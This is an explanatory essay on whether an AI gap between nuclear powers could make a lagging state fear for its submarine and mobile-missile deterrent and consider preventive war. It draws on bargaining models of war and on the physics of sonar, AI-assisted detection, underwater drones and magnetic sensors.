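# Could falling behind in AI make a state fear for its nuclear deterrent, and escalate?

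## What is the feared sequence of events?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive the enemy's first strike. States therefore highly value a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have this capability, neither can gain by striking first, because the other's retaliation would be ruinous.

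Some of the safest nuclear weapons are safe only because they are hidden. A state with much better AI than its rival might learn to track the rival's missile submarines and mobile missile launchers, and might then be able to destroy them. No state has shown that it can do this. But a nuclear-armed government that was falling behind in AI might fear that its rival could, and might act on that fear years before the danger was real.

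### How nuclear forces survive an attack

Counterforce is the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Its most ambitious form is the disarming strike, a first strike meant to destroy so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the attacker could tolerate any retaliation. That standard is hard to meet. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that the one British submarine at sea at any given time carries about 40 warheads. An attacker who destroyed the rest of the British arsenal but missed that submarine would still face all 40.

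Survivability is the likelihood that a state would have enough nuclear forces left after an attack to retaliate. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, planners have pursued it by hardening their weapons, concealing them, or keeping so many, of such varied kinds, that some will get through.

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds a long-range missile, and a warhead has to land close by to wreck it. But a silo cannot move, and *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, observes that accurate weapons undermined this protection long ago. A single missile with several separately aimed warheads can threaten up to ten silos. States can compensate with launch on warning, which means firing their missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands.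 Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason, and China appears to be building the means to do the same.

Bombers also need warning, because they are easy to destroy on the runway and much harder to destroy once they have scattered or taken off. Ballistic missile submarines and mobile launchers need far less warning. The submarines hide at sea with long-range nuclear missiles, while mobile launchers are vehicles that carry and fire a nuclear missile and survive by moving and hiding. An attacker who does not know where a mobile launcher is has to bombard its whole patrol area or leave it alone. Better tracking would hurt submarines and mobile launchers most, since everyone already knows where the silos are.

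### Who depends on hiding

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads in January 2026. The table sorts their estimates by means of delivery.

| State | Military stockpile | For submarines | For land-based missiles | For aircraft | Other or in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 928 | 1,092 | 586 | 1,794 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,895 | 800 | 1,005 | – |
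| China | 620 | 72 | 509 | 20 | 19 |
| France | 290 | 240 | – | 50 | – |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | – | – | 105 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 104 | 48 | 26 |
| Pakistan | 170 | – | 126 | 36 | 8 |
| Israel | 90 | 10 | 50 | 30 | – |
| North Korea | 60 | – | 60 | – | – |

(Russia's 1,794 are shorter-range weapons, spread over all its services.)

A breakthrough in tracking would affect some of these states more than others. The United Kingdom's nuclear force consists entirely of four submarines, and France assigns more than four-fifths of its warheads to its four submarines. The United States assigns about half of its stockpile to 14 submarines and keeps all 400 of its deployed land-based missiles in silos. Russia has 13 missile submarines and 272 launchers for its Topol-M and Yars missiles, some in silos and some on vehicles. China has six submarines, 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles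 and a large new force in silos. Progress in finding submarines would not affect Pakistan and North Korea, which have no operational missile submarines, but both rely heavily on launchers mounted on vehicles, so progress in finding those could be disastrous for them.

### The argument in six steps

1. A nuclear-armed state loses ground in AI. A rival may simply outpace it, or an attack may wreck its AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and chip plants on which AI development and use depend.
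2. The rival turns its lead into better tracking. AI may help it to sift images and signals from many sensors, or may speed up the science behind new ones.
3. The losing state's deterrent becomes findable, to the point where a disarming strike looks possible.
4. The losing state foresees this. It expects a window of vulnerability, a future period in which its nuclear forces will be open to a disarming strike.
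5. It cannot trust the rival's restraint. Theorists call this a commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength, and a deal that would suit both sides can fail as a result.
6. It acts while its forces still work.

The list follows the order of the reasoning, which differs slightly from the order of events. The state acts before steps 2 and 3 have happened.

Different papers describe different steps in the sequence. On the second and third steps, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that AI-based intelligence may make missiles and submarines much easier to locate, and that every nuclear power will then have to assume a higher risk of losing them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that an attacker might destroy these forces with precise conventional weapons, and so would not have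 to use nuclear weapons first. On the last step, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will disable a threatening AI project rather than wait for a rival to turn it against them. A frightened state might also attack targets other than the rival's AI.

Each step can fail, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several of the reasons. Some analysts think that espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon holds that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an AI far more capable than people. Policymakers may never foresee the danger, because they are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also possible that an AI lead would not yield better sensors, or that the rival would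 find a credible way to show restraint. A state that does see a window of vulnerability coming may respond without fighting, for example by building more submarines.

If each of the six steps had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a one in 64 chance. But this calculation understates the risk, because steps 2 and 3 don't have to happen for the state to act, as long as its leaders believe they will.

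### Four motives that are easy to confuse

Fear for a nuclear deterrent can lead to violence in several ways, which writers on AI do not always distinguish. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), goes from "preemptive action" to "preventive war" in consecutive sentences, though the two are different.

A preventive attack is one launched because the attacker expects to be in a weaker position later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor because Israel feared it might eventually help Iraq build a nuclear bomb. Iraq had no bomb at the time and was not about to attack.

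A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue over whether Egypt meant to attack.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure is the temptation to fire weapons before the enemy can destroy them. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. If Soviet leaders had believed the report, they would have had minutes to launch their silo missiles or risk losing them.

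Inadvertent escalation can happen without any such intention on either side. Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that ordinary conventional operations can unintentionally threaten an enemy's nuclear forces, and that the enemy may then respond as if a disarming strike had begun. Something close to his scenario occurred in May 2025, when India's conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that, according to Kristensen and Korda, probably have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

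Preemption requires an enemy who seems about to strike. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure requires an attack on the way or losses that mount while leaders deliberate, and inadvertent escalation requires a conflict already in progress. Only a preventive attack can begin in a calm period, when the attacker chooses. Prevention is therefore the most important motive when nothing forces a quick decision, and a separate theory addresses why a state might choose war under those conditions.

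A slow threat also gives sceptics an argument, because it leaves a state time to adapt. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a state will be less inclined to attack if it believes it has time to respond to an AI-driven disruption, whereas fear of a rival's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. But *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that systems critical to strategic defence generally take a very long time to modify. The first of the new American Columbia-class submarines, for instance, will not go on patrol before 2031. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace, before the last of the twelve planned boats had deployed. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a state could have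 years of notice and still not have enough time to adapt.

### Where the idea came from

People wanted to use AI against hidden missiles long before the current AI boom. Geist and Lohn describe an American research project of the late 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, which tried to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. The AI of the time was not capable enough. In 2017, Lieber and Press argued more broadly in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technological change was eroding states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals, and recommended that the United States improve its own counterforce capabilities.

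Geist and Lohn's paper grew out of three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, at which specialists in AI and in nuclear security looked ahead to 2040. The participants disagreed about whether AI could find an adversary's retaliatory forces. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that learn to generate convincing fakes, replied that states could fool the tracking systems.

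The paper's argument that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing" has lasted, and it does not depend on who was right. Geist and Lohn added that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. They supported this with a RAND model of an attack on mobile launchers. A launcher can drive away while a warhead is in flight, so covering one launcher would take three of the large warheads on American submarine missiles, even with a flight time of only ten minutes. With cruise missiles fired from nearby, it would take one or two warheads. A state that saw such weapons gather around its borders might conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them.

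The paper is historically important, but its value as evidence is limited because it records what about 50 workshop participants thought, not how any government has behaved. The danger it describes in most detail is also a crisis in which opportunities to attack last only minutes, which is quite different from a state worrying about the next decade. The most alarmed participants did mention one slower response, in which the threatened state expands its arsenal.

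Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, extended the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Following OpenAI, they define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world, because the losers can still retaliate. If AGI does undermine deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to strike back.

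They lean, with some hesitation, towards the first possibility. Nuclear weapons are old, simple machines and, on their account, not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and physics limits how much usable sound from a submarine can travel through churning seawater. They accept that AI might attack the systems that transmit launch orders. For the second possibility, they describe specific desperate measures. A government might spread the authority to launch among more people, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. A weak state might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter. A state could adopt any of these measures in peacetime without attacking anyone, but they would all raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

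Goldstein and Salib's division leaves out a case that Geist and Lohn's work suggests. A state might stop believing in its deterrent even though the deterrent is technically sound. The first possibility would then hold, but the state might still take the desperate measures described in the second.

Opinion has remained split since then. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. Rendall and colleagues worry that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis, but they doubt that such fears would lead to preventive war. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. Their one exception is that either country might risk war, as the United States did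 in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, if the alternative were to accept a rival's decisive advantage.

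## Why might a state fight now over a danger that lies years ahead?

War destroys lives and wealth, so for almost any war there is a peaceful bargain that both sides would have preferred. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. Leaders may bluff about their strength or their willingness to fight, and so misjudge each other. They may also understand each other perfectly but still fail to agree, because nobody can force either side to keep the bargain later. This commitment problem can start a war over something that has not happened yet, even in a calm year.

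### The preventive motive

The political scientist Jack Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, linked the strength of the motive for preventive attack to how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and how likely they think their state is to win a war now with acceptable losses.

Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than preventive wars because most wars have several causes. In a later article, *Preventive War* (2011), he wrote that he could think of no war for which the motive alone had been sufficient. He also argued there that leaders worry more about a shift in power they expect to be permanent. British leaders in the mid-1930s thought Germany's military advantage would be temporary, and Levy regards this belief as the critical reason for their appeasement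 policy. He added that a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves less time to build weapons, find allies or come to terms with the rival.

Even a limited shift in military power can provoke an attack if it carries the rival over an important threshold. Levy's clearest example is a rival acquiring nuclear weapons. The ability to find submarines could be another, at least for a country like the United Kingdom, which may have only one missile submarine at sea.

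A declining state also has alternatives to war. It can arm, look for allies or try to revive its economy, and sometimes it accepts its decline, as Britain did when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

### Why the two sides cannot simply make a deal

In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory or influence. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. Both states know the rising one will be stronger from the second period onwards.

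Once it is stronger, the rising state will demand so much that its rival only just prefers accepting to fighting. It cannot credibly promise in advance to ask for less, because no court or police force could hold it to its word. The most it can offer as compensation is everything at stake in the present period. If that offer, together with a meagre share later, is worth less to the declining state than a war now, the declining state attacks. Fearon's condition for this is:

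δr₂ − r₁ > C(1 − δ)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rising state's chances of winning a war before and after the shift, and C is the declining state's losses from a war. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both states give each period relative to the one before.

Neither state in this model is mistaken or malicious. They agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and the declining state need not expect an attack. Fearon argues that it fights to avoid the poor terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. He illustrates this with 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth making.

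A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent would be in a similar position. The country ahead in AI might not intend to launch a disarming strike. But if it could launch one and survive, the weaker government would have to take that into account in every later dispute, and would probably give way more often.

The weaker side has a commitment problem too. Fearon points out that if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give way, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now. The automatic "dead hand" that Goldstein and Salib describe would be a very dangerous way to make that commitment.

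Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. He compared the shift in each period with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total value after each side has received as much as it could secure by fighting. If the shift is larger than the surplus, the rising state cannot credibly offer enough to buy its rival off. When both states are very patient, this happens in Powell's version of the preventive-war model if:

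Δ(1 − d) > d

Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning, and d is the fraction of the contested value that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the value, an increase of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If it destroys a quarter, the increase has to exceed 33 percentage points. If it destroys half or more, no increase is large enough, because the chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

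Fearon and Powell model the losses from war differently, which matters greatly when the war might be nuclear. In Fearon's condition, war causes a one-time loss. As states become more patient, the term (1 − δ)² shrinks towards zero, so even a ruinous loss hardly counts against an endless future. Powell noticed the same feature in a related model of Fearon's and suggested that it was perhaps more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of all benefits, present and future. Powell's assumption is surely better for a war that could kill much of a country's population.

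Writers on AI have drawn different conclusions from this theory. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the risk of war is significant, while Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability low in absolute terms. The risk depends largely on how the cost of war compares with what the declining state expects to lose if it doesn't fight.

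### A simple condition

A simplified version of the model makes that comparison easier. Two states are contesting something worth 1 today and W over the whole future. The declining state wins a war now with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c. If it keeps the peace, it expects a share q of the future.

Going to war is then worth p(1 + W) − c to the declining state. The best peaceful offer gives it everything today and a reduced share later, which is worth 1 + Wq. So war pays only if:

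W(p − q) > (1 − p) + c

The left side is the part of the future that the state expects to save by fighting now. The right side is the part of today's stake that it gives up by fighting, plus the cost of the war.

Suppose the future is worth ten times as much as the present (W = 10) and the declining state has an even chance of winning a war now (p = 0.5). The table shows the greatest losses at which war would still be worthwhile.

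| What the leaders expect if they keep the peace | Expected share q | W(p − q) | War pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their share will certainly fall to 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| A 20% chance of losing everything; otherwise their share stays at 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| They will certainly lose everything | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |

The middle row is closest to the situation of a government worried about AI, for which a steep decline is possible but not certain. Its leaders would accept only a seventh of the losses that leaders certain of such a decline would accept.

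A nuclear war would do damage on a different scale. Everything at stake in the example, present and future, is worth 11. If a nuclear war would cause a loss of 50, fighting one is always worse than not fighting, however pessimistic the leaders are about q and however confident they are of winning.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure W or c for a real government. The limit of 0.5 in the middle row is sensitive to what the state holds today. If it holds only half of today's stake and its rival offers nothing more, the limit doubles to 1. The result for nuclear war is much less sensitive to the assumptions. Leaders certain that their share would fall to 0.1 would need to value the future at more than 126 times the present before a war costing 50 became worthwhile. In the middle row, they would need to value it at more than 505 times the present.

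The formula also assumes that peace costs nothing, which may be wrong. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state fights because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Andrew Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012) similarly explains the Iraq War by the costs of arming in peacetime. A state that had to keep adding submarines to stay ahead of a rival's sensors would have the same reason to prefer war, if the war were cheap. But it is hard to see how the cost of the submarines could approach that of a nuclear war.

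### The deterrent still works today

The state fears losing a nuclear deterrent that it still has. Both sides' nuclear forces can survive an attack today, so a war between them now could ruin both. A preventive war would therefore mean fighting when war would do the most damage, to avoid a danger that is still years away.

Much of the theory of preventive war grew out of cases in which the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. A state that attacked a nuclear-armed rival to save its own deterrent would risk the nuclear attack that the deterrent exists to prevent. Levy quotes Otto von Bismarck's remark that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". In his earlier article, Levy cites political scientist Richard Betts's 1985 estimate that the likelihood of preventive war had been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age, while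 preemption had been considerably more likely. Levy qualifies the estimate with "if correct".

A state has less reason to hold back from smaller attacks. Suppose that the leaders in the middle row of the table could sabotage the rival's AI programme and cut the chance of losing everything from 20% to 10%. Their expected share of the future would rise from 0.4 to 0.45, a gain of 0.5. If nuclear war would be a loss of 50, the sabotage is worth attempting only if the risk of it starting a nuclear war is below 1%.

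That limit depends heavily on what the leaders believe and how long the damage lasts. Leaders who were certain of falling to a share of 0.1, and thought sabotage would prevent this entirely, would accept a risk of just under 8%. But Levy warns that a strike may not be worth the risk if the adversary can rebuild within a few years. If the sabotage in the first example lowered the danger for only a fifth of the future, the acceptable risk would fall to about 0.2%. A government would struggle to tell a 0.2% risk from a 2% one, so it could easily take a risk that its own values did not justify.

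### What a state gains by waiting

A deterrent that still works also gives the state time to learn more, and that time can be very valuable. Return to the middle row and suppose that a limited war would bring a loss of only 0.4. Fighting now is then worth 5.1 and never fighting is worth 5, so war is the better choice under the formula. Now suppose that the state will find out in time whether the danger is real, and can still fight on the same terms if it is. While it waits, it enjoys today's stake in peace, which is worth 1. Four times out of five the danger turns out to be imaginary, and the state's share of the future is worth 5. One time in five it has to fight for the future, with an expected result of 4.6. Waiting is therefore worth 5.92 altogether, compared with 5.1 for fighting now.

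Waiting would be better than fighting even if the state had only an 11% chance of learning the truth in time. A state that holds half of today's stake, rather than all of it, would need a 65% chance for waiting to be better.

Several scholars have reached related conclusions with fuller models. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what power shifts are coming. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities and keep updating those estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the older models predict. According to PRI (2021), the political scientist Robert Schub argues that a state is more likely to keep the peace when its rival is about to change leaders, because the next leader may be less aggressive. If the next leader is no less aggressive, the weapons the state bought in the meantime will work just as well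 in a later war.

A state worried about its deterrent would dispute Schub's last point, because it fears that the weapons it has now will not work later. Waiting is valuable only while the state can still act on what it learns.

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that watches a rival's nuclear weapons programme through imperfect intelligence. Unless the two states reach a deal, the watching state attacks only when the bomb seems imminent. Much then depends on luck in how fast the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. The rival may get the bomb by surprise, its suspected progress may cause a crisis, or the watching state may start a preventive war by mistake. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits this pattern, and that a programme's progress and intelligence estimates of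 it explain how most such confrontations went.

A state that waits therefore keeps the peace in the early years but postpones the danger to a later date, when it may believe it has run out of time. AI could make that moment hard to recognise. A nuclear test is difficult to hide, but software that combines sonar, radar and satellite data could improve with no outward sign, and a government that had learned to find its rival's submarines would have good reason to keep that secret.

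Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain why this kind of secrecy is dangerous. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. When a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace holds. When the state can hide the investment, it may try to complete it before the rival can respond. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

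Their argument fits AI-based tracking well in that the investment would be easy to hide, especially since the same AI systems have civilian uses. It fits badly in that the threat of preventive war would deter a nuclear-armed state much less than a state without the bomb, because carrying out the threat could be suicidal. The leading state might therefore not hold back even if its investment were visible. The same risk would make a suspicious rival much more cautious about striking on thin evidence.

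### When leaders might attack anyway

Real leaders may be less cautious than the leaders in these models. They might, for example, believe that their decline is certain and irreversible. In the example, this belief raises the largest loss they would accept from a war from 0.5 to 3.5, a large increase but still far below the 50 needed to make nuclear war worthwhile.

Certainty that a war is coming could be a reason to start a nuclear war now. The formula measures the future in shares of a contested prize, but a state without a working deterrent could lose far more than its share, because its rival might destroy it. Suppose that this destruction would also count as a loss of 50, and that the state's share of the future would otherwise be 0.1. A nuclear war now would then make sense only to leaders who were at least 93% sure that destruction was coming anyway. Leaders have sometimes felt that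 sure about conventional wars. Levy quotes Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, saying in 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came the better. Leaders would have to be extraordinarily fatalistic to conclude the same about a nuclear war because of a rival's progress in AI, though those who already believed that a war was coming might need much less persuading.

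Leaders might also underestimate the losses from a war, and this is probably the most serious weakness in the reassuring calculation. Leaders considering a limited war multiply the full loss of 50 by their own guess of the chance that the war will turn nuclear. If we ignore all other losses, leaders certain of falling to a share of 0.1 would fight if they put that chance below 7%. Leaders in the middle row would fight if they put it below 1%. A government that had convinced itself that its rival would back down could put the chance below either figure.

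Psychology can make leaders either less or more willing to fight now. Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, thought that politicians very rarely gamble at unlimited stakes for a speculative gain in the distant future. Levy adds that elected leaders suffer the political damage from a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. Both points imply a smaller W, which makes war less attractive. But Levy also cites evidence that people take greater risks when they face losses, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. The simple formula assumes that leaders judge a gamble by its average result, but a leader who cannot bear to lose the national deterrent might take a gamble that is bad on average if it offers some chance of losing nothing.

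Finally, leaders may believe that they are near their last chance to act. They would then see no value in waiting for new information, because they could no longer act on it. In the example where war costs 0.4, this belief would lead the state to fight instead of waiting. If war cost 50, the state would still not fight, because even on the last possible day, fighting has to be better than living with the consequences of not fighting.

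A last chance may also encourage a settlement. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely either early, when a nuclear programme is rudimentary, or late, when the other side believes it is close to success. A late deal is more generous to the state with the programme, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces it. But a state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and press on. If this carries over to AI, the leading state might keep improving its tracking to win concessions for stopping, and so bring its rival closer to deciding that waiting is unsafe.

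## Could AI make ballistic missile submarines trackable?

A state can threaten its rival's submarines only if it can find them, and finding them is mostly a problem of physics. Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves, including radar, and light fades within a few hundred metres. Sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. AI can help a navy extract more information from the signals its sensors receive, but it cannot make those signals stronger. Most of the recent technical work concludes that AI will make submarines somewhat easier to find, but will not expose a quiet fleet in the open ocean within the next two decades or so.

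### Passive sonar

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones (hydrophones) to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits no sound, so the submarine cannot tell that anyone is listening. But passive sonar gives only the direction of a noise and perhaps a rough distance (Tom Stefanick, *Undersea nuclear forces*, 2025). The listener has to manoeuvre and take several bearings to locate the submarine.

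Engineers measure sound in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB means ten times the power. The sonar equation gives the amount by which a submarine's noise can weaken on its way to the hydrophones before the listener misses it:

tolerable loss = source level − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

The source level is the submarine's noise one metre away, and the noise level is the background noise of the sea. Array gain is the improvement from combining many hydrophones. The detection threshold is how far the signal must then stand above the noise before the system reports a contact. Navies keep the real values secret, but with illustrative values of 110, 65, 20 and 5 dB, the tolerable loss is 110 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 60 dB.

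If sound spreads equally in all directions, it loses 20 log₁₀ r decibels over r metres. A loss of 60 dB then corresponds to 1,000 metres, so the listener has to come within about 1 km of the submarine.

If better processing lets a detection system recognise a signal a quarter as strong (a 6 dB lower detection threshold), its range doubles from 1 km to 2 km, and the area within range grows from about 3 square kilometres to about 13. But American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

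The gain is larger where the surface and the seabed confine the sound, because the sound then spreads cylindrically and its loss grows with 10 log₁₀ r instead of 20 log₁₀ r. The table uses spherical spreading for the first kilometre and compares spherical with cylindrical spreading beyond that. It leaves out absorption by the water and any overlap between sensors.

| Gain from processing | Range, spherical | Sensors to cover 10 million km² | Range, cylindrical after 1 km | Sensors to cover 10 million km² |
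|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 km | 3.2 million | 1 km | 3.2 million |
| 6 dB | 2 km | 800,000 | 4 km | 200,000 |
| 20 dB | 10 km | 32,000 | 100 km | 320 |

A gain of 20 dB would make submarines much easier to find in waters that carry sound well, so whether AI could make them trackable depends largely on how many decibels it can add.

Changes in ocean conditions can easily cancel a gain of 6 dB. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, north of Norway and Russia, shipping has recently been adding about 10 dB of noise per decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming is changing how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well submarines can hide.

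Navies can listen over the longest distances with large arrays on the seabed. Researchers whose work Stefanick attributes to the Chinese navy estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 km wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. Broadband processing adds up noise over many frequencies, while narrowband processing picks out single tones, such as the hum of a pump.

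| Sensor | Processing | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| Seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| Seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

A few seabed sensor arrays could monitor a strait, at least until an enemy jammed them or cut their cables. To monitor a whole ocean, a navy would need thousands of arrays, many of them in waters its rival could reach. A missile submarine on patrol also moves slowly, which makes it harder to detect.

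### What AI adds to listening

A detection system can miss a real submarine or raise a false alarm, and making it more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. During a search, the software decides thousands or even millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine. If it made a million decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in every 10,000, the crew would have to check 100 false contacts an hour.

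AI can improve this trade-off by learning what real submarines sound like, and it can also save the crew time. In July 2026, the US Navy tested a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX near Hawaii (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors called sonobuoys, and the software helped crews identify what the sensors picked up. According to Lockheed Martin, a crew could follow eight sonobuoys at once, double the previous number, and operators could retrain the software on a new sound in under five minutes, but neither figure shows that the system can detect submarines from farther away.

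Experts disagree about how much this kind of help matters. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, argued in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that navies have enough good sensors, but that these produce more data than people can sort through. If so, AI would help with the main problem. Stefanick thinks the main problem is the signal itself. He notes that the most successful systems combine neural networks with older signal processing and knowledge of ocean physics, and that published systems still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise.

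Both are probably right, in different places. A strait full of hydrophones produces more data than analysts can handle, and AI should help a lot there. In the middle of the Pacific, most of the sensors a navy could deploy would be too far from the submarine to pick up useful data.

AI also needs examples to learn from. A navy can record its own coastal waters for years, but it gets few recordings of a rival's missile submarine on a quiet patrol. Stefanick expects AI to help the side protecting submarines near home at least as much as the side hunting them. The defender could also use AI to make decoys more convincing, but he considers this only a modest improvement because a loudspeaker playing a recording of a real submarine already works fairly well.

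### Active sonar

As submarines have become quieter, navies have relied more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. A silent submarine still reflects sound, although coatings can absorb some of it.

An active sonar pulse weakens on the way to the submarine and again on the way back. With spherical spreading, a 6 dB gain in processing therefore extends the range of active sonar by only about 40%, but doubles the range of passive sonar. Stefanick cites ranges of 3.5 to 5 km for one type of active sonar in the Yellow Sea. The submarine can usually detect the pulse from much farther away and turn away.

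Navies can make evasion harder by putting the sonar transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others. The submarine's crew then knows that someone is searching but not where the receivers are. AI could help position this equipment and distinguish a submarine's echo from those of rocks and wrecks. But AI could not hide the transmitter's pulses, so a country that covered an ocean with active sonar would reveal its search.

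### Trailing by uncrewed vehicles

A navy that cannot search the whole ocean might instead follow each submarine from its port. Crewed American submarines followed Soviet ones this way during the Cold War, when the American submarines were much quieter. Uncrewed underwater vehicles would be cheaper, and AI could steer them without a human operator.

Energy is the first obstacle to trailing submarines with uncrewed vehicles. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large vehicle that, with an improved power source, could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or about 2,780 km in 12 days at 9.3 km/h. Missile submarines stay at sea for months, so each vehicle would have to hand over the trail to another at a place nobody could predict.

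The vehicles would also have to call for a replacement without alerting the submarine. Stefanick assumes that they could signal each other over 10 km, though he thinks a signal that carries that far would already be too loud to be secret. To have a replacement within reach everywhere in 10 million square kilometres, a navy would need about 100,000 vehicles. With a range of 50 km it would need only 4,000, but the submarine could detect the louder signal even more easily. A vehicle could instead surface to call by satellite, but it would probably lose the submarine.

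AI would remove one real obstacle by letting an underwater vehicle steer around reefs and fishing nets, and follow a target by its bearing alone, without human help. It would do less to overcome the limits on energy and communication. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, stresses the same limits in an interview with O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*. He says the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater vehicles. China paraded two very large ones in September 2025, but he says there is no way to know whether vehicles like these work. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, however, expects the seabed to become more transparent as countries deploy more of these vehicles.

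### Magnetic sensors

A submarine's steel hull, often about 170 metres long, slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect this from about 1 km away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range takes a sensor eight times as sensitive.

Quantum sensors, which use the behaviour of atoms to measure magnetic fields very precisely, have raised hopes of detecting submarines from farther away. 19FortyFive, a defence news site, describes a Chinese study of a quantum sensor carried by a drone, and Stefanick mentions claims of a 6 km range for sensors of this kind. Detecting a submarine at 6 km would require 216 times the sensitivity needed at 1 km.

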